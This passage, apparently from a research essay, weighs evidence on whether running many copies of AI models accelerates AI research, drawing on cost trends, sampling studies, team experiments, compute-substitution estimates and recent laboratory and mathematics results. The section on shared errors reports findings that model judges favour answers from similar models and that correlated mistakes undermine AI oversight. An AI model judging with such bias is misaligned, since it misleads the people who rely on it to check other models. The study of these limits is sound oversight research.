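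But the cost of the most difficult work AI can do may be rising. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examined tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI agents can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Over seven years, the number of tokens agents generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold, and the models had grown 4,000-fold. Ord divided the cost of each task by its length to compare the hourly rate with an engineer's $120. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, half of which it failed.

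A fixed budget therefore buys fewer copies as the work gets harder. A budget of $1 million an hour would pay for about 77,000 copies at $13 an hour each, but only about 8,300 at $120. Ord calls his evidence moderate and suspects that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were several times too high.

Both trends can hold because one concerns the price of a fixed level of performance and the other the price of the best performance available. If the price of a fixed level falls 13-fold a year, work that costs $120 an hour would cost about $9 an hour after one year. Ord also expects costs to come down after a delay. A company that wants to automate routine work can wait, but a developer trying to start an intelligence explosion needs its best models for research immediately and has to pay the higher price.

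### Experience gained on the job

Even if an instance is cheap to run, it may lack an experienced employee's ability to learn on the job. Patel raised this objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he described a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a developer could easily train a model to do this. Patel replied that people are valuable because nobody has to build a special training process for each small part of their job. A new colleague learns from a few corrections how a laboratory prepares its slides, then learns the next task the same way. Every copy of a model has the same general training, but its weights normally stay fixed while it works, so what it learns on the job does not become part of the model.

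One remedy is to have instances keep notes and read them before each task. The notes lengthen their contexts, and Epoch AI estimates that chips produce about one-fortieth as many tokens with requests of 128,000 tokens as with requests of 8,000. Training the experience into the weights would avoid the extra compute that instances use each time they consult their notes.

Patel expects that AI will be able to learn at work within a decade or two. He thinks people underestimate how much this will matter, because billions of instances could then "copy and merge all their learnings". He describes a proposal by the AI researcher Beren Millidge in which instances do different jobs and a central model periodically trains on what they have learned. A thousand instances could pool their experience in one training run, while a thousand scientists who each spend a year in a different laboratory can pass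 on theirs only slowly, by writing and teaching.

One reader of the essay replied that even if a model needs a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job, a developer could still train it faster than a person learns by pooling data from tens of thousands of instances. The reader made an exception for skills such as winning a war, which nobody can practise in a thousand separate places. Patel himself expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand instances working as consultants would each learn a great deal but the millionth would seldom encounter anything new. He thinks AI companies will make early progress soon on models that learn at work, but that matching people at it may take another five to ten years.

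## Tests of whether more copies get more research done

At 01:11:04 Patel returned to his doubt about copies that all have the same ability. He suggested that nobody adds much to AI progress without being close to the level of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He said that companies like the trading firm Jane Street could hire mediocre people to free up the time of the brilliant ones, but don't. Shulman accepted that some researchers add more than ten times as much as the average employee, but replied that AI research is also an experimental field in which much of the work is engineering.

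Two of his other answers do not rely on the number of copies. One was about speed. If AI systems could do what individual researchers do, a population the size of the human field running 100 times as fast would do a century of research in a year (01:06:40). The other was that a larger model is generally a better buy than more calls to a smaller one, until the costs even out (01:33:11). A fair test of copying would hold the model fixed, add instances, and compare the gain with what the same money buys in a better model. Most of the evidence meets only some of these conditions.

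### Many attempts at one problem

Two instances with identical weights can still give different answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the computer draws one at random, so each attempt at a problem can take a different route. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. If ten attempts are independent:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

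If the ten attempts are identical, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 20%. Real cases usually lie between identical and independent attempts, because problems differ in difficulty. A model that solves half of its problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half also has an average success rate of 20%. Ten attempts at each problem would solve about 50% of them, and so would a thousand.

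*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested whether a model solves more problems when it makes more attempts. A DeepSeek coding model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, the same model fixed 56% at least once, so the whole gain came from repetition. The best system then available fixed 43% in a single attempt.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains why such gains continue but slow down. The chance of failing every attempt at a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but tests also include problems the model almost never solves, and these eventually make up most of the remaining failures. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has less than a 10% chance of solving it in 1,000 attempts. It would almost certainly solve it with 100,000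 attempts, as would a better model that succeeds once in 100 attempts and has only 1,000. For hard problems, a hundredfold rise in the success rate therefore helps about as much as a hundred times as many copies, though more copies don't help if the success rate is zero.

Some improvements also let a model do in one attempt what used to take many. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after training that rewards correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the earlier versions solved more of the problems when given enough attempts, which suggests that the training had made the attempts more alike.

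### Picking out the right answer

An 89% chance that at least one of ten answers is right is useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. In Brown and colleagues' software test, programs checked each proposed fix. On mathematics problems, they also tried selecting answers without such a check. As the number of attempts by a small Llama model rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the best selection method chose a correct answer, using majority voting or a second model's scores, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

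Voting fails whenever a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer 20% of the time and that wrong answer 30% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

A flawed checker sets another limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If attempts succeed 20% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

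0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 83%

On a problem where attempts succeed 1% of the time, only 17% of accepted answers are correct. Extra copies produce more accepted answers but don't raise that percentage. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this point in *Inference Scaling fLaws* about programming tests, which let some faulty programs through. They concluded that repeated attempts by a weak model may never match one attempt by a strong model.

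Computers can check mathematical results unusually well, but there is no comparable test for a proposal for a new line of research. A proof in the formal language Lean either passes a computer's check or fails it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of unsolved problems chosen so that a program can test any proposed solution.

### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, which may make a second model less useful for checking the first. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so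 did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves.

Both studies compare different models, so they probably understate the overlap between copies of one model. They support Patel's worry about variety and suggest that the problem might get worse as models become more capable. But multiple-choice tests offer few ways to be wrong, so they are weak evidence about whether instances with different instructions, notes or experimental results would pursue different ideas.

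### Instances working as a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Google and their collaborators, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of team, model and task. In one kind, the agents worked separately. In the other three, they had a coordinator, talked to each other, or did both.

The results depended mostly on the task. A team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent on a planning task in Minecraft, where each step changes what the next step can use. The agents in those teams spent their effort on messages and lost track of the plan. Teams whose members worked separately also multiplied errors far more than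 teams with a coordinator.

The Google team gave single agents and teams comparable budgets of tokens. Their experiment therefore tests whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing among several instances. It doesn't test what an owner gains by buying more chips to run more instances. It does allow a comparison between adding agents and using a better model, since adding teammates tended to bring little or to reduce the score once a single agent could complete about 45% of a task's cases. The planning results also support Shulman's answer about speed, because a faster instance finishes a sequence of steps sooner, while extra instances may not speed it up.

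### Researchers and computing power

Unlike a planning game, AI research also requires testing most ideas on chips. If copies of a model replace the researchers but the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, progress depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from what companies had bought. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. A company that spends its money well will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages:

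log(compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, the same quantity that governs bottlenecks in Jones and Tonetti's formula. In the first version of the estimate, compute per researcher rose steeply as compute became cheaper. This gave a σ of about 2.6, which means that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the leading models. Those models had grown so much that experiments at that size had not become cheaper, even though a chip-hour had. The number of such experiments per researcher barely changed with the relative prices of experiments and researchers. In this version they estimated σ at roughly zero, which means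 that adding researchers helps little without a proportional increase in experiments, and vice versa.

If labour and compute start with equal shares of spending, a hundred times as many researchers on a fixed stock of chips would raise research output about 36-fold under the estimate that σ is 2.6, and not at all under the estimate that it is zero. The data are not enough to determine which estimate is right, because that depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. The sample is also small, at four companies, and their human staff may be a poor guide to AI workers, which might design better experiments or predict more results without running them.

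### Choosing experiments well

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much a researcher can get out of a fixed amount of compute. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each run has one Nvidia H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall.

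Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding model and limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The frontier models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

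Jaffe and Sherburn ran one Researcher at a time, so these gains came from better models and not from more instances. The comparison favours the humans a little, since it compares the average of a model's runs with the best of several people's. A person's run cost $9,123 on average and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so one person's run costs as much as 32 of the model's. Nobody has tested how much better the best of those 32 would be. Those 32 runs would also need up to 1,280 hours of chip time in total. Because the model costs so much less than a person, chip time makes up about a third of the cost of its run, compared with about 1% of the cost of a person's, at the $2.50 an hour that the study assumes.

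More chips do not necessarily shorten the work. A researcher with one chip for forty hours can run several rounds of experiments, using the results of each to plan the next, while forty chips for one hour only allow more experiments in a single round. Jaffe and Sherburn did test a different way of spending more on inference, by making the older Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high for 53% more money, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. At the recent rate of progress, waiting about six weeks for a better model would have brought the same improvement.

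Every Researcher could see a reliable score, which made the tasks easier than real research in one important way. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. Models were also worse than the best experts at judging chance variation. Those experts measured the variation first and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

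Jaffe and Sherburn also found that none of the models' 540 final submissions had a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' entries had none either, and most of them, like those of the stronger models, combined known methods. A 40-hour task may leave little time for anything else.

TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose problems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 77%. Weak judgement in choosing problems matters more for copies than for people, because a thousand copies with the same preferences may all pursue the same unpromising idea.

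Jaffe and Sherburn explored what their trend would imply for a self-sustaining loop, starting from an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, better AI helps only by getting more research work out of each unit of inference. This effect is about 0.09 for each point on Epoch AI's index of model capability, and the loop requires 0.154. Better choice of experiments could add as much as 0.151. In a fully automated laboratory, that would be enough for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it would be enough only in the upper half of their range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because the calculations assume that efficiency grows as fast in a large laboratory as it did on one chip.

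### The speed-up at Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses internal data from a laboratory that already runs many instances. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent 11 weeks on performance data for released and unreleased models, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

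Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, estimated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. The figure fits METR's estimates, since 80% of one doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4%. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Shulman had expected the feedback to become important once AI raised researchers' productivity by 50% to 100%, so on this estimate Anthropic has reached that point.

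The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's models also improved over the same period in which the world's capacity to run agents grew several-fold, so the before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of more instances from the effect of better models. To separate them, a company would have to give some teams more instances of the same model and other teams a newer model with the same compute.

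### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics shows how much AI can do when checking is reliable and no experiments are needed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months, and calls this unprecedented in the history of science. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis.

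Developers could copy their models just as cheaply in 2025, when the mathematical news was that AI models had won gold medals in a competition for school students. This suggests that better models are the main cause of the progress since then. OpenAI's release of 372 results in October 2026 supports this. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents on each problem. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens for ten earlier results cost about $2,000 in total.

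Copying still mattered, because it let OpenAI try so many problems. Leech and colleagues say the company gave the model 4,000 problems and it produced results on about 9% of them. At three hours per problem, one instance would need 12,000 hours, or 500 days, while 4,000 instances could finish in three hours. A mathematician with the same success rate could not attempt 4,000 problems in a lifetime. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the price per result rises to between about $1,100 and $11,000, which is still very cheap for research mathematics.

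People then have to absorb the results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects some of the ideas to find practical uses once the relevant mathematicians understand them. He adds that society could remove this bottleneck by leaving the work of understanding and applying the ideas to AI, but that this would have a downside he would rather avoid.
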